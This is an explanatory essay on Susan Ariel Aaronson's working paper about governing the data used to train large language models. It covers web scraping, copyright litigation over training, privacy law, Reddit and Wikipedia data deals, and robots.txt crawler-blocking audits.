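# Susan Ariel Aaronson's "Data Dysphoria" on governing the data behind large language models

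## What the paper argues and how language models get their data

*Data Dysphoria* (2023) is a working paper by Susan Ariel Aaronson on the governance of the data behind large language models, the programs that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. A large language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Much of that text belongs to, or describes, people who had no part in gathering it. Data governance means the laws, policies and technical arrangements that control how organizations collect, use, share and delete data. Aaronson argues that governments regulate data one type at a time, with one law for personal data and another for copyrighted works, while developers train models on a mixture of types from many countries. As a result, the existing rules become hard to enforce, or no rule applies.

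Aaronson is a research professor of international affairs at George Washington University. She directs its Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, which maps how countries govern public, proprietary and personal data. She has also written about trade agreements and cross-border data flows, and the paper reflects that background in its attention to data that crosses borders.

### The two versions

The university's Institute for International Economic Policy posted the paper on 30 August 2023 as working paper 2023-07. An economics catalogue lists the same 29-page paper under a shorter title, *The Governance Challenge Posed by Large Learning Models*. In 2023, Aaronson called large language models "large learning models." A Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, published her revision in March 2024 as *Data Disquiet*.

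Both versions focus on web scraping, in which a program called a crawler or bot automatically copies websites, and both discuss the same four issues. Three hardly changed: how scraping affects copyright holders, how it affects people whom privacy law is supposed to protect, and how little protection there is for those who write the content of open-access websites. These sites, such as Wikipedia and Reddit, have no paywall, and users contribute most of the material.

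Aaronson reworded the fourth issue. In 2023 she approached it through the debate over open-source and closed-source models (roughly, models whose developers publish the code and data, or keep them private), which in her view exposed a lack of rules for the "quality and validity" of data sets. In the revision's introduction, she drops that debate and refers to "accuracy, completeness and representativeness", although a later heading keeps the 2023 wording. The new version is clearer because openness determines whether outsiders can inspect a data set, and a data set that anyone can inspect may still leave out most people who are not online.

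The revision also covers later events, including the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI in December 2023 and the European Parliament's approval of the EU's AI Act in March 2024.

### From web page to model

Aaronson describes two kinds of data. The first is data sets that the developer has created, collected or acquired, including synthetic data, which a computer generates to supplement or replace real data. The developer controls these data sets and can treat them as proprietary. The second is scraped data, which a developer can gather with its own crawler or, more quickly, take from an existing scrape. Scraped data raises more legal problems because it can include works copied without permission and personal information that people never agreed to share.

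Developers then combine the data sets and filter out redundant, incomplete or low-quality text. They train a transformer, a type of neural network, on what remains. It learns patterns in the text and gradually becomes good at predicting how a passage continues.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, documented all this in some detail for its first LLaMA model in February 2023. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) gave the following mixture in *LLaMA*. The shares are proportions of the text used in training, and the third column shows how many times the largest models were trained on each source.

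| Source | Share | Passes | What Meta used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 67% | 1.10 | English pages from five scrapes of the web, 2017 to 2020 |
| C4 | 15% | 1.06 | A public, ready-filtered version of Common Crawl |
| GitHub | 4.5% | 0.64 | Computer code under three permissive licenses |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 2.45 | Articles in 20 languages, from summer 2022 |
| Books | 4.5% | 2.23 | Project Gutenberg and a collection called Books3 |
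| ArXiv | 2.5% | 1.06 | Scientific papers |
| Stack Exchange | 2% | 1.03 | Questions and answers from its 28 largest sites |

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that a nonprofit maintains. Because C4 derives from it too, 82 percent of the model's training data came from a general scrape of the web. Meta's researchers removed duplicate lines from the five scrapes, along with pages that were not in English and text that a simple statistical model rated low in quality. They then trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random pages, and discarded those that did not resemble the references. Wikipedia's volunteers therefore shaped far more of the training data than the 4.5 percent they wrote. The full data set contained about 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

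Aaronson correctly reports the shares for Common Crawl, C4, GitHub and Wikipedia, but then adds "smaller amounts from other data sets in the public domain." This is wrong about the books in two ways. Their share was as large as Wikipedia's, and only the Gutenberg titles are in the public domain, meaning out of copyright. Meta took Books3 from a larger collection described in *The Pile* (2021), which traces Books3 to a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) describes Books3 as around 200,000 books from pirate sources, most of them less than twenty years old and so still in copyright. Meta had called its data "publicly available," which means only that anyone could obtain it.

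The slip hides some of the best evidence for her case. A single 4.5 percent slice of the training data held both free classics and pirated novels, and the same model was also trained on licensed code, Wikipedia articles written by unpaid editors, and web pages that may contain personal details about anyone.

### What developers stopped disclosing

Meta's list was already unusual when it came out. Touvron and colleagues complained in the same paper that most existing models relied on data that was unavailable or undocumented, citing "Books – 2TB" as an example.

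Aaronson's revision describes how companies came to disclose less about their training data. OpenAI's first GPT paper (2018) identified its main training set as BooksCorpus, a collection of over 7,000 unpublished books in genres such as fantasy and romance. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) mentioned only public data and data licensed from third parties. It gave no details of how OpenAI had built the data set, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

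Meta made the change in five months. In July 2023 Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, described 2 trillion tokens of training text as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources." They added that they had excluded data from Meta's own products, tried to remove certain sites with a lot of personal information, and given extra weight to the most factual sources, but they did not name those sources or give their shares of the mix. Aaronson finds Meta similarly vague about fine-tuning, the later stage of training on example answers. Meta set aside millions of third-party examples and used a smaller number from its own vendors, but described neither group.

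Her account jumps from 2018 to 2023, however, and what OpenAI did in between complicates the story. For GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, published a table of five data sets with the size and weight of each:

- filtered Common Crawl, 60 percent
- WebText2, a scrape of linked web pages, 22 percent
- Books1 and Books2, 8 percent each
- Wikipedia, 3 percent

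(The figures are rounded and add up to 101.) This breakdown was more detailed than the 2018 model had needed, since that model was trained on one collection of books. OpenAI's disclosure therefore seems to have dropped sharply sometime between 2020 and 2023 rather than declined steadily. But the 2020 paper was already vague about some of the data in its table. It describes Books1 and Books2 only as "internet-based books corpora," so nobody outside the company could tell which books they contained.

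A novelist who learns that a company used Books3 can search it for her novels, but "a new mix" gives her nothing to search. Even the LLaMA table doesn't provide full data provenance, a record of where data came from and how it has changed since. It describes the changes well, but for the 82 percent of the data that came from the open web, it names an archive and leaves out who wrote the pages and on what terms. That may be why Aaronson, in a slide presentation called *The Data Governance Gaps*, puts the papers on GPT-3 and the first LLaMA under the heading "Firms Don't say much about Data Provenance."

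Companies have a commercial reason to keep quiet about their data. Aaronson cites economists who argue that if returns to data grow with scale, a firm that gains control of the data early can keep its lead for a long time.

### The argument and its premises

Aaronson's thesis rests on four premises:

1. Developers train language models on a mixture of data types.
2. The data reaches them through a global supply chain that outsiders can barely see into.
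3. Many actors, in many countries, share responsibility for what comes out.
4. Governments write rules by type of data (personal data, intellectual property, public data) and generally not by use or purpose.

Aaronson concludes that government responses have been piecemeal. In the revision, she specifies that policymakers have not considered the data mixture as a whole, have not settled whether scraping across borders is legal, and have paid too little attention to provenance.

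LLaMA's data alone shows the mixture. On shared responsibility, Aaronson relies on *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* by Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023). They describe systems for which several organizations are responsible at once, and an "accountability horizon" that limits how far along the chain any participant can see. They also warn that cross-border chains encourage regulatory arbitrage, where a company picks the country whose rules suit it. Aaronson applies their argument about algorithmic supply chains in general to data, and concludes that accountability there is "diffused and opaque."

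Evidence from 2026 mostly supports her on the supply chain. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model developers and searched public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026. From over 13,000 documents, they extracted a network of about 9,700 organizations, or 4,520 after dropping those that rarely appeared. They still call the relationships between these organizations "sparsely documented" and note that public documents omit private deals. The network covers chips, money and staff as well as data, but it leaves out individuals, so it doesn't show how many people's writing ends up in a model.

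The same researchers stress how concentrated resources and control are at the top of the chain, which is hard to reconcile with the premise of shared responsibility. In her own revision, Aaronson says about 20 firms have the means to build such models. If so few companies decide what goes into the training data, a regulator knows where to start asking. Website owners and businesses that build on somebody else's model can fairly say that responsibility is diffuse, but that is a weaker excuse for the company that chose the sources and ran the filters.

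The paper's conclusion also does not fully follow from its premises. Rules for each type of data can still work when a data set contains several types. If a blog post is copyrighted and contains personal data, copyright and privacy law can both apply to it. The rules fail when nobody outside the company can find out whether the post is in the data set. The case against governing data by type therefore depends mostly on opacity, and it would be considerably weaker if developers fully disclosed their sources.

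Aaronson instead proposes a systemic approach, which the 2023 abstract defines in two parts. Policymakers would first recognize that a chatbot is a complex system, with data from different sources and links to other systems that different people design, own and control. They would then govern it through what a report for the US National Academy of Sciences called "a governance ecosystem that cuts across sectors and disciplinary silos." This would also involve seeking out and addressing the concerns of many stakeholders.

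This definition is thin. It requires officials to understand something and consult widely, but a privacy regulator could do both without knowing what to demand from whom. The revision's proposal to govern data by objective is closer to a usable standard. The objective is data sets that are accurate, complete, representative, transparent and accountable.

### Enforcement problems and governance gaps

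In the revision's conclusion, Aaronson mentions "enforcement problems and governance gaps" but doesn't say which of the four issues belong to each category. Her slides classify most of them. Copyright and personal data are enforcement problems because laws exist, but an opaque supply chain makes them hard to apply. Content on sites like Reddit and Wikipedia is a governance gap because, in her view, the people who write it have no protection for their work. The slides list the reuse of government data as another gap and leave out data quality, but data quality clearly belongs there, since Aaronson objects in both versions of the paper that no clear and universal rules exist for it.

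Disclosure could do much to solve an enforcement problem, because it would give rights holders and regulators information they could act on. But in a governance gap, it would only show people more precisely what they cannot object to. The two problems sometimes overlap. A long Reddit comment, for example, may well be copyrighted and may also reveal a good deal about the person who wrote it.

### How far the method reaches

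Aaronson uses qualitative methods to describe what governments have done and judge whether it amounts to a system. She covers only governments that had taken specific steps on web scraping, language models or generative AI, and she acknowledges that they are not a representative sample by income, expertise or geography.

Governments that had already acted were the most likely to have a systemic approach, so its absence among them gives her central claim some support despite the way she selected them. In the revision, she reports one partial exception, China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which deal with intellectual property, personal data and the quality of training data together. But the sample cannot show how common piecemeal responses are worldwide, and it leaves out countries that were relying on older, general laws without announcing anything new. She also doesn't compare governments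 that regulate data by type with any that do not, so the paper cannot establish that governance by type caused the failures she describes.

Timing is a further difficulty, because by the abstract's count only eight months had passed since ChatGPT appeared. Legislatures rarely produce a coherent system that quickly, and some of what looked piecemeal in August 2023 may have been at an early stage.

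## Copyright and privacy: laws that scraping makes hard to enforce

Two of the paper's four issues, copyright and privacy, are problems of enforcement. On copyright, Aaronson blames developers for not documenting where their data came from and not making sure they have the right to use it. Without records, copyright owners cannot show that a developer copied their work, and the developer cannot show that a license or an exception covers its sources. Aaronson points to *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2021 proposal that every data set come with a sheet describing what is in it and how its makers collected it.

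Aaronson's own survey of national laws shows that owners who find their work in a data set often have no legal claim, contrary to what this explanation assumes.

### Exceptions to copyright

Several governments have passed or considered a text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission. Japan and Singapore have gone furthest. Japan's 2018 law lets anyone mine a work if the purpose is not to "enjoy" it, as a reader enjoys a novel, and the use does not unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. Singapore's 2021 exception covers both commercial and noncommercial machine learning. Aaronson adds that Japanese officials said in May 2023 they would not enforce some forms of copyright, but the headline of one article she cites refers to content with "obscure copyrights," which would be a much narrower concession.

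The EU's 2019 copyright directive also has an exception, but owners can opt out of it. Aaronson doubts the directive settled the matter, and reports that some people wanted the AI Act to specify whether language models may include copyrighted works and when developers must pay royalties. The British government planned an exemption, then began to reconsider after a parliamentary committee warned in August 2023 that the plan could reduce the arts to mere "inputs" for AI. The United States has no specific rule. Developers there rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works and that courts apply case by case.

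Even if a Japanese novelist found her book in a complete list of a model's training data, she might have no claim, because Japan's legislators narrowed copyright. Provenance matters more in the EU, where copyright owners who have opted out need to know whether a crawler took their work anyway. Such large differences between laws also leave room for the regulatory arbitrage that Cobbe, Veale and Singh warned about.

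### What hiQ v. LinkedIn decided

Aaronson mistakenly writes that US courts have upheld scraping as a form of fair use, as long as nobody uses the data to harm society, a firm or an individual. Her two sources are a guide to web scraping and a news article by Whittaker (2022), *Web scraping is legal, US appeals court reaffirms*, about a dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ Labs, a company that used public LinkedIn profiles to analyze why employees leave their jobs.

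That case centered on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. LinkedIn wanted to block hiQ from its members' public profiles, but the appeals court upheld a preliminary order against LinkedIn. As the law firm Proskauer (2022) explains, the court did so because hiQ had "raised at least serious questions" about whether its scraping was lawful under that act. Even if computer-access law allows a company to visit a page, copying the page's contents can still infringe copyright.

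Aaronson writes that it is unclear whether scraping by AI developers is fair use. That was accurate in March 2024. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, describes a June 2025 ruling as the first substantive decision on fair use and generative AI.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

That ruling was *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Three authors had sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In 2021 and 2022 the company downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books: the 196,640 in Books3, at least five million from a pirate site called Library Genesis, and at least two million from another. In 2024 it instead bought millions of print books, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

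Judge William Alsup had to weigh the four fair use factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. He applied them separately to each set of copies.

| Copies | Fair use? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Made to train models | Yes | Training had a very different purpose from the books, and the authors did not allege that Claude gave users infringing text |
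| Scanned from purchased books | Yes | Each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for |
| Pirated and kept in a library | No | Anthropic could have bought the books, and kept even those it had decided not to train on |

The authors argued that models would flood the market with competing books. Alsup assumed this was true, but compared their argument to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competition. He also accepted that a market for training licenses could develop, but held that copyright law did not entitle the authors to it.

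The ruling partly supports Aaronson's emphasis on provenance, because whether Anthropic could keep a copy depended on where it came from. Alsup also counted gaps in Anthropic's evidence against the company, since a defendant has to prove fair use. Anthropic argued that it had needed the pirated books for training, but it resisted showing the court which ones it had used, and it took back a spreadsheet of its training mixtures after handing it over.

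But Anthropic had plenty of records. Most of the file names in Books3 identified the book inside, and the company downloaded catalogs of titles, authors and ISBNs for the other two collections. Aaronson describes a failure to document data, but the main problem here was that the authors had difficulty getting to see the records, which a lawsuit could partly overcome.

Judge Alsup found that the training was fair use even though some of the training copies were made from pirated ones. But he doubted that any developer could justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it could have bought a copy.

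Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated library, but the case ended in a $1.5 billion settlement. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, says the court approved the settlement in July 2026 and calls the sum a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. This overstates the settlement's relevance to training, because Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on that issue and the coming trial was about piracy.

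### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta against thirteen authors in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Meta had tried to license books to train its Llama models, found it harder than expected, and downloaded pirated copies. According to the US Copyright Office's summary, Chhabria also found training "highly transformative" and refused to count lost license fees as harm. But he held that the use of pirate libraries did not "move the needle" in this case.

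He disagreed with Alsup about competition. In his view, a model that can produce endless competing books might harm authors even if none of those books copies theirs. He called this "market dilution" and considered the argument highly relevant, but the plaintiffs had not properly developed it. According to Publishers Weekly, he said the ruling did not establish that Meta's training was lawful, only that these plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments." Law360 reported in *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit* that a separate claim about Meta's use of peer-to-peer networks to download the books was still pending after the ruling.

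*Kadrey* is a difficult case for Aaronson's argument. The writers who sued knew that their books were in Meta's data sets, and they lost anyway. They would have needed evidence about book sales and Llama's output to win on market dilution, and no datasheet would contain that evidence.

### The first appeal

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The defendant, a startup called Ross Intelligence, built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from opinions. The drafters based many of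 the questions on headnotes.

Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc.* "an ordinary copyright case." Ross had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw, so the use was not fair.

The case also shows that copying is much easier to prove when the training material is in evidence. The trial judge compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the underlying opinions. For 2,243 headnotes, he found that the memo question was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that its contractors had copied headnotes.

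Commentators disagree about how far the decision reaches. Ross's system returned passages from existing opinions rather than generating new text. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, takes the view of rights holders that the court's reasoning threatens chatbot developers too. Mills goes further and reads the decision as ruling out fair use wherever a market for training licenses exists or is emerging. The court's own summary of its holding is narrower, resting on direct competition and similar purpose, which fit a rival search engine better than a general chatbot. In early November, Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, still described the question as unsettled.

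### The case against a new copyright regime

Developers and some authors' groups argue that existing law gives the right answer. Their main argument is the one Alsup made in *Bartz*, that people have always read books, absorbed their style and written new ones, and copyright has never let authors charge for each of those steps. Copyright protects the author's expression but leaves grammar, methods and ideas free for anyone to use. Anthropic added that negotiating licenses would cost more than the licenses were worth.

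Authors Alliance, a group that campaigns for broad access to knowledge, called Alsup's analysis "thoughtful and well-reasoned" in *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025). In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), the group objected that the court had done fair use a disservice and had misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

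If this side is right about training, developers don't have to pay copyright owners or disclose their sources to them, and most of the copyright problem Aaronson describes disappears. But under Alsup's reasoning, developers must still obtain their copies lawfully, and outsiders need records to check that they have. In May 2025, the US Copyright Office took the middle position that some training uses may be fair while others may not, as EconoTimes reports in *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026).

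Licensing weakens the argument from cost. Aaronson reports that OpenAI agreed to pay for part of the Associated Press's text archive, and that the *New York Times* sued the company over the use of its articles. In *Bartz*, Alsup noted that Anthropic had written to major publishers about licenses and then let the talks lapse, while another large technology company soon reached a deal with one publisher. Developers can clearly make deals with organizations that own large archives, but it is much less clear how they would negotiate with millions of bloggers. Aaronson also points out that even the media deals pay the companies and not their journalists.

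### Why consent fails for scraped data

Personal data is harder to trace than books. Details about a private person may be scattered across other people's posts, old news stories and membership lists, sometimes without her full name. Even with a complete list of the websites in a data set, she would not be able to tell whether it included her details.

Most data protection laws allow organizations to process personal data only under certain conditions, the best known being the person's consent. Aaronson explains that consent rarely works for scraped data because the developer has no contact with the people in the data and no practical way to find and notify them. They posted a photograph or a comment for one purpose, and the developer reuses it for another that they may never have heard of. They would also find it extremely difficult to prove that a particular model used their data.

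In August 2023, a Polish security researcher filed a complaint accusing OpenAI of breaking the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. He said the company could not fully explain how it had processed people's data. If he was right, OpenAI could not have given people enough information to consent, even if it had been able to reach them.

### Italy's action against ChatGPT

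Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted more forcefully than any other regulator. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT in Italy over suspected violations of the GDPR. It then listed measures OpenAI had to take by the end of April, including adding age checks to keep minors out and changing the legal basis it claimed for processing Italian users' data. OpenAI announced new privacy disclosures and controls, and the service returned on 28 April.

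The Garante got quick results because it could cut off OpenAI's access to Italian users. It had much less power over scraping that had already taken place, and neither of the two measures Aaronson names would let Italians find out what the model had learned about them. The investigation continued after the service returned, and in December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. The company contested the fine.

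### Scraping without consent

On 24 August 2023, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner and 11 of its counterparts abroad issued a joint statement warning that scraping incidents were increasing, especially on social media. They stressed that websites hosting publicly accessible personal data must protect it from unlawful scraping. Aaronson reports this statement at the start of her section on copyright, although it deals with privacy. A regulator can identify a social network more easily than an unknown scraper, but putting this duty on websites makes one company responsible for stopping another's conduct.

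Solove and Hartzog, in *The Great Scrape* (2025), want duties on both. They argue that scraping personal data conflicts with nearly every basic principle of privacy law, including transparency, consent, limits on reuse and the rule that organizations should collect no more than they need. They reject the defense that public data is free to take. The GDPR largely protects such data, and the US Supreme Court has recognized privacy interests in a car's movements on public roads and in public records that are hard to find in practice. Solove and Hartzog add that most lawsuits over scraping are between companies, so courts rarely hear from the people whose data is scraped. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, for example, two companies fought over access to other people's profiles.

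Still, they oppose a total ban on scraping. Search engines, archives, journalists and researchers all scrape, and if websites blocked scrapers too effectively, the internet would become a set of closed sites. A strict consent rule would have much the same effect, because a search engine cannot ask everyone named on the web for permission.

This is the strongest argument for relying on "legitimate interests," a ground in the GDPR that does not require consent. An organization must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that aim. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepted that AI developers may use this ground if they pass the test, which is applied case by case. Developers can improve their chances by removing personal data before training, as Meta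 said it had tried to do with some websites for Llama 2.

This test is hard to apply because a developer has to weigh the interests of people it has not identified, in data it may not have examined closely. People can object to the processing, but only if they know about it. Poor provenance is therefore a problem for this test as well as for consent.

Like the GDPR, Solove and Hartzog would require a legitimate basis for scraping. But the GDPR lets a company start from its own commercial aims, while they would make the public interest the main consideration. A company like Clearview AI, which scraped more than three billion images to build a facial recognition system for police forces, would have to show that the public gained from the collection. A medical researcher or a web archive could do that far more easily.

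## Open websites and data quality: problems that few rules cover

Aaronson uses a dispute at Reddit to show what data governance leaves out. In June 2023 the site's management decided to charge outside developers for access to its data, including those who used it to build chatbots. On 12 June the unpaid moderators of thousands of Reddit forums began a protest. The decision cut off apps they relied on to moderate.

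Reddit could claim payment for running the site, but so could the users who write the posts and the moderators who keep the forums usable. Money paid to Reddit doesn't automatically reach users or moderators. In Aaronson's account, many moderators opposed the charge itself and felt that management ignored their work. They weren't asking for a share.

Wikipedia contributors also complained that chatbots were cannibalizing the encyclopedia. Prashanth Chandrasekar, chief executive of the programming forum Stack Overflow, warned of a "tragedy of the commons" if AI companies trained on developers' answers and gave nothing back to the public.

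Aaronson draws three questions from these disputes: whether developers should pay the sites they scrape, whether and how they should also pay the people who write and moderate the content, and whether a few big companies should control the result. She found no country that had addressed the first two, but competition authorities in Sweden and several other countries had opened inquiries into the third. The US Federal Trade Commission was also looking into whether companies such as Reddit may sell what their users write.

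### Who has been paid

Companies have since answered the first question by contract. Reddit signed licensing deals in January 2024 worth $203 million over several years, according to Fortune (2024). Fischer (2026) recounts in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* that Google reportedly pays about $60 million a year and that OpenAI made a similar deal later in 2024.

The market for data deals may be narrower than investors hoped. When Reddit reported its results in July 2026 without a new data deal, its shares fell 21 percent in a day, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

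The reported terms send the money to Reddit and mention no share for users. Even a generous split would give most of them very little. Fischer puts Reddit's non-advertising revenue, which includes data licensing, at $48 million for the third quarter of 2026, and its archive at more than 27 billion posts and comments. At that rate, an equal split would give about 0.7 cents per item per year, or roughly seven dollars a year to someone who had written a thousand comments. Aaronson's question of "if so, how" is therefore hard to answer. Compensating contributors as a group, for example through better moderation tools, looks more practical than sending millions of tiny payments.

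Wikipedia's case is different because its license already lets anyone reuse the text, subject to conditions such as attribution. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the site, instead sells companies a data service. In January 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners alongside Google and several smaller firms. BestMediaInfo's *Wikimedia expands AI data deals with Amazon, Google, Meta and others* notes that the foundation has not disclosed the financial terms. The money supports the site, whose editors remain volunteers.

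### Reddit in court

Reddit has also sued companies that took its data without a deal. In June 2025 it accused Anthropic of training on users' personal data "without ever requesting their consent," according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic said it disagreed and would defend itself.

Anthropic's main procedural argument was that Reddit was really making a copyright claim, but had presented it as something else because Reddit doesn't own the copyright in users' posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a California state court. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) reports that the judge found the claims rested instead on Reddit's contractual limits on access, strain on its servers, its privacy promises to users, and alleged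 misrepresentations by Anthropic. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects that other plaintiffs may now bring similar claims over scraping.

A second suit accuses the company SerpApi of scraping Reddit content to sell to Perplexity. A Manhattan federal judge let most of the suit go ahead, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Critics think Reddit should lose, and Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) describes the suit as part of a wider effort by companies to restrict access to the web and charge for it.

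These cases complicate Aaronson's claim that contributors to open sites lack protection. Reddit users formally have a stronger right to their posts than the site does, since any copyright is theirs. But a single user has little reason to sue over a few comments, while Reddit has terms of service, server logs and lawyers. Reddit relies partly on its users' privacy and consent in court, but any damages would go to Reddit because it is the plaintiff.

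### Have contributors withdrawn?

Aaronson warned that people might hoard their material or stop taking part in open sites, leaving less information for everyone. Li (2023), in *Data Scraping Makes AI Systems Possible, but at Whose Expense?*, describes fan fiction writers who had already withdrawn, deleting their stories and flooding their pages with irrelevant text after learning that AI companies had scraped their work. Li argues that people who publish online can only stop sharing with the public or let companies do as they like.

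Reddit's figures show no general loss of users. The site averaged 97.2 million daily visitors in the third quarter of 2024 and 130.3 million in the second quarter of 2026. Those counts include people who only read, so they are weak evidence about how much people write.

In October 2026 Reddit announced that it would become mainly a logged-in service, starting with tests outside the United States. According to Rijo (2026), in *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years of open browsing*, 77.7 million of the site's 130.3 million visitors, or 60 percent, were logged out. In Marketplace's *Reddit pivots to a login-only experience* (2026), the Cornell researcher Sarah Gilbert says the change will shut out people who are used to reading without joining.

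Scraping was only one of Reddit's reasons for the change. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told Fischer that logged-in users also spend more time on the site and are easier to target with ads. Reddit will keep its homepage open, and people who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will still see the linked post. The change supports Aaronson's prediction of a less open web, but here the platform is withholding the content, partly for advertising.

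Wikipedia recruits its editors from its readers, so a drop in visits could gradually leave it with fewer contributors. Google now places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, in its search results, and people who find their answer there may never visit the encyclopedia. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that a University of Washington paper estimated that the summaries cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5 percent. That loss is modest, and Google disputes the measure. Elisabet Carrera, who runs Wikimedia Norway, says in Teknisk Ukeblad's *KI-søk kan true Wikipedias modell* (2026) that AI search undermines the site's whole model.

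### What robots.txt can and cannot do

Websites usually turn crawlers away with a file called robots.txt, a convention from the 1990s. It lists crawlers by name and the pages each one is asked to avoid, so a site can admit Google's search crawler and refuse OpenAI's GPTBot. The major search engines honor this request, but it is not legally enforceable and has no effect on copies already made.

Aaronson cites a 2023 count by Originality.AI in which 306 of the top 1,000 websites blocked GPTBot. Only 85 blocked Google-Extended, the name Google uses for AI training, and 28 blocked "anthropic-ai."

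In 2024 Longpre, Mahari and colleagues carried out a much larger audit, *Consent in Crisis*, for a research group called the Data Provenance Initiative. They took the 2,000 web domains that supplied the most text to each of three public training sets derived from Common Crawl (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). This gave 3,950 domains after overlaps, and they added a random sample of 10,000 others. They then used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to recover each site's robots.txt file and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

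Restrictions rose sharply after OpenAI and Google published names for their AI crawlers in 2023. Among the largest domains, the share of text on sites that completely barred at least one AI-related crawler rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year, depending on the data set. Across the full data sets, it rose from about 1 percent to between 5 and 7 percent. The rise was largest among news sites, where nearly 45 percent of text was off limits to at least one crawler, up from 3 percent a year before.

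Because blocking a single crawler was enough to count, these totals overstate what any one developer lost. The breakdown for the largest domains in C4 shows how uneven the blocking was in April 2024:

| Crawler's owner | Share of text on sites that blocked it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google (AI training) | 9.8% |
| Cohere | 4.9% |
| Meta | 4.1% |
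| Internet Archive | 3.2% |
| Google Search | 1.0% |

The gap between the first and third rows reflects a large loophole. Sites holding at least 12.6 percent of this text refused OpenAI but admitted Common Crawl, whose archive any developer can download. Site owners' terms of service also contradict their robots.txt files. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms restricted the use of 45 to 55 percent of all the text in the three data sets, far more than robots.txt did, and that most crawlers ignore such terms.

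They forecast that by April 2025 robots.txt would close off a further 7 to 11 percent of the text from the largest domains. Robots.txt only asks crawlers to stay away, and by 2026 some sites were no longer relying on such requests. Reddit's login plan puts a barrier in front of crawlers, and the Wikimedia Foundation slows down certain scrapers, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026).

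As news sites, forums and social media platforms block crawlers, the crawlers that comply collect proportionally more from shops and company websites. People who refuse to be scraped are protecting a legitimate interest, but they also make the remaining data worse by the standards Aaronson wants to apply.

### Accurate, complete and representative

Aaronson wants training data to be accurate, complete and representative. She doesn't define these terms closely, but they mean different things. A data set is inaccurate if it contains false or outdated statements. It is incomplete if it omits information the model needs. It is unrepresentative if some people or subjects take up far more or less of it than they should, even when every sentence is true.

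Scraped data has trouble with all three. A scrape captures the web at one moment, including its errors, and developers struggle to spot falsified material in such large collections. It also misses any content that sites have blocked. Aaronson cites a Mozilla study warning against treating Common Crawl as representative of the web, since Facebook and the *New York Times*, among others, block it. She also quotes a warning from the US standards agency NIST that developers may choose data for its "accessibility and availability" rather than its suitability.

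Aaronson's main example of poor representation is people who are not online. Citing the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, she reports that 34 percent of the world's people had never used the internet in 2022. About 40 percent of people in Africa were online, compared with 80 to 90 percent in Europe and the Americas. The word "never" is probably too strong, because the ITU counts people as users only if they have been online in the past three months. In *Facts and Figures 2025*, the agency estimated that 2.2 billion people, about a quarter of the world, were still offline.

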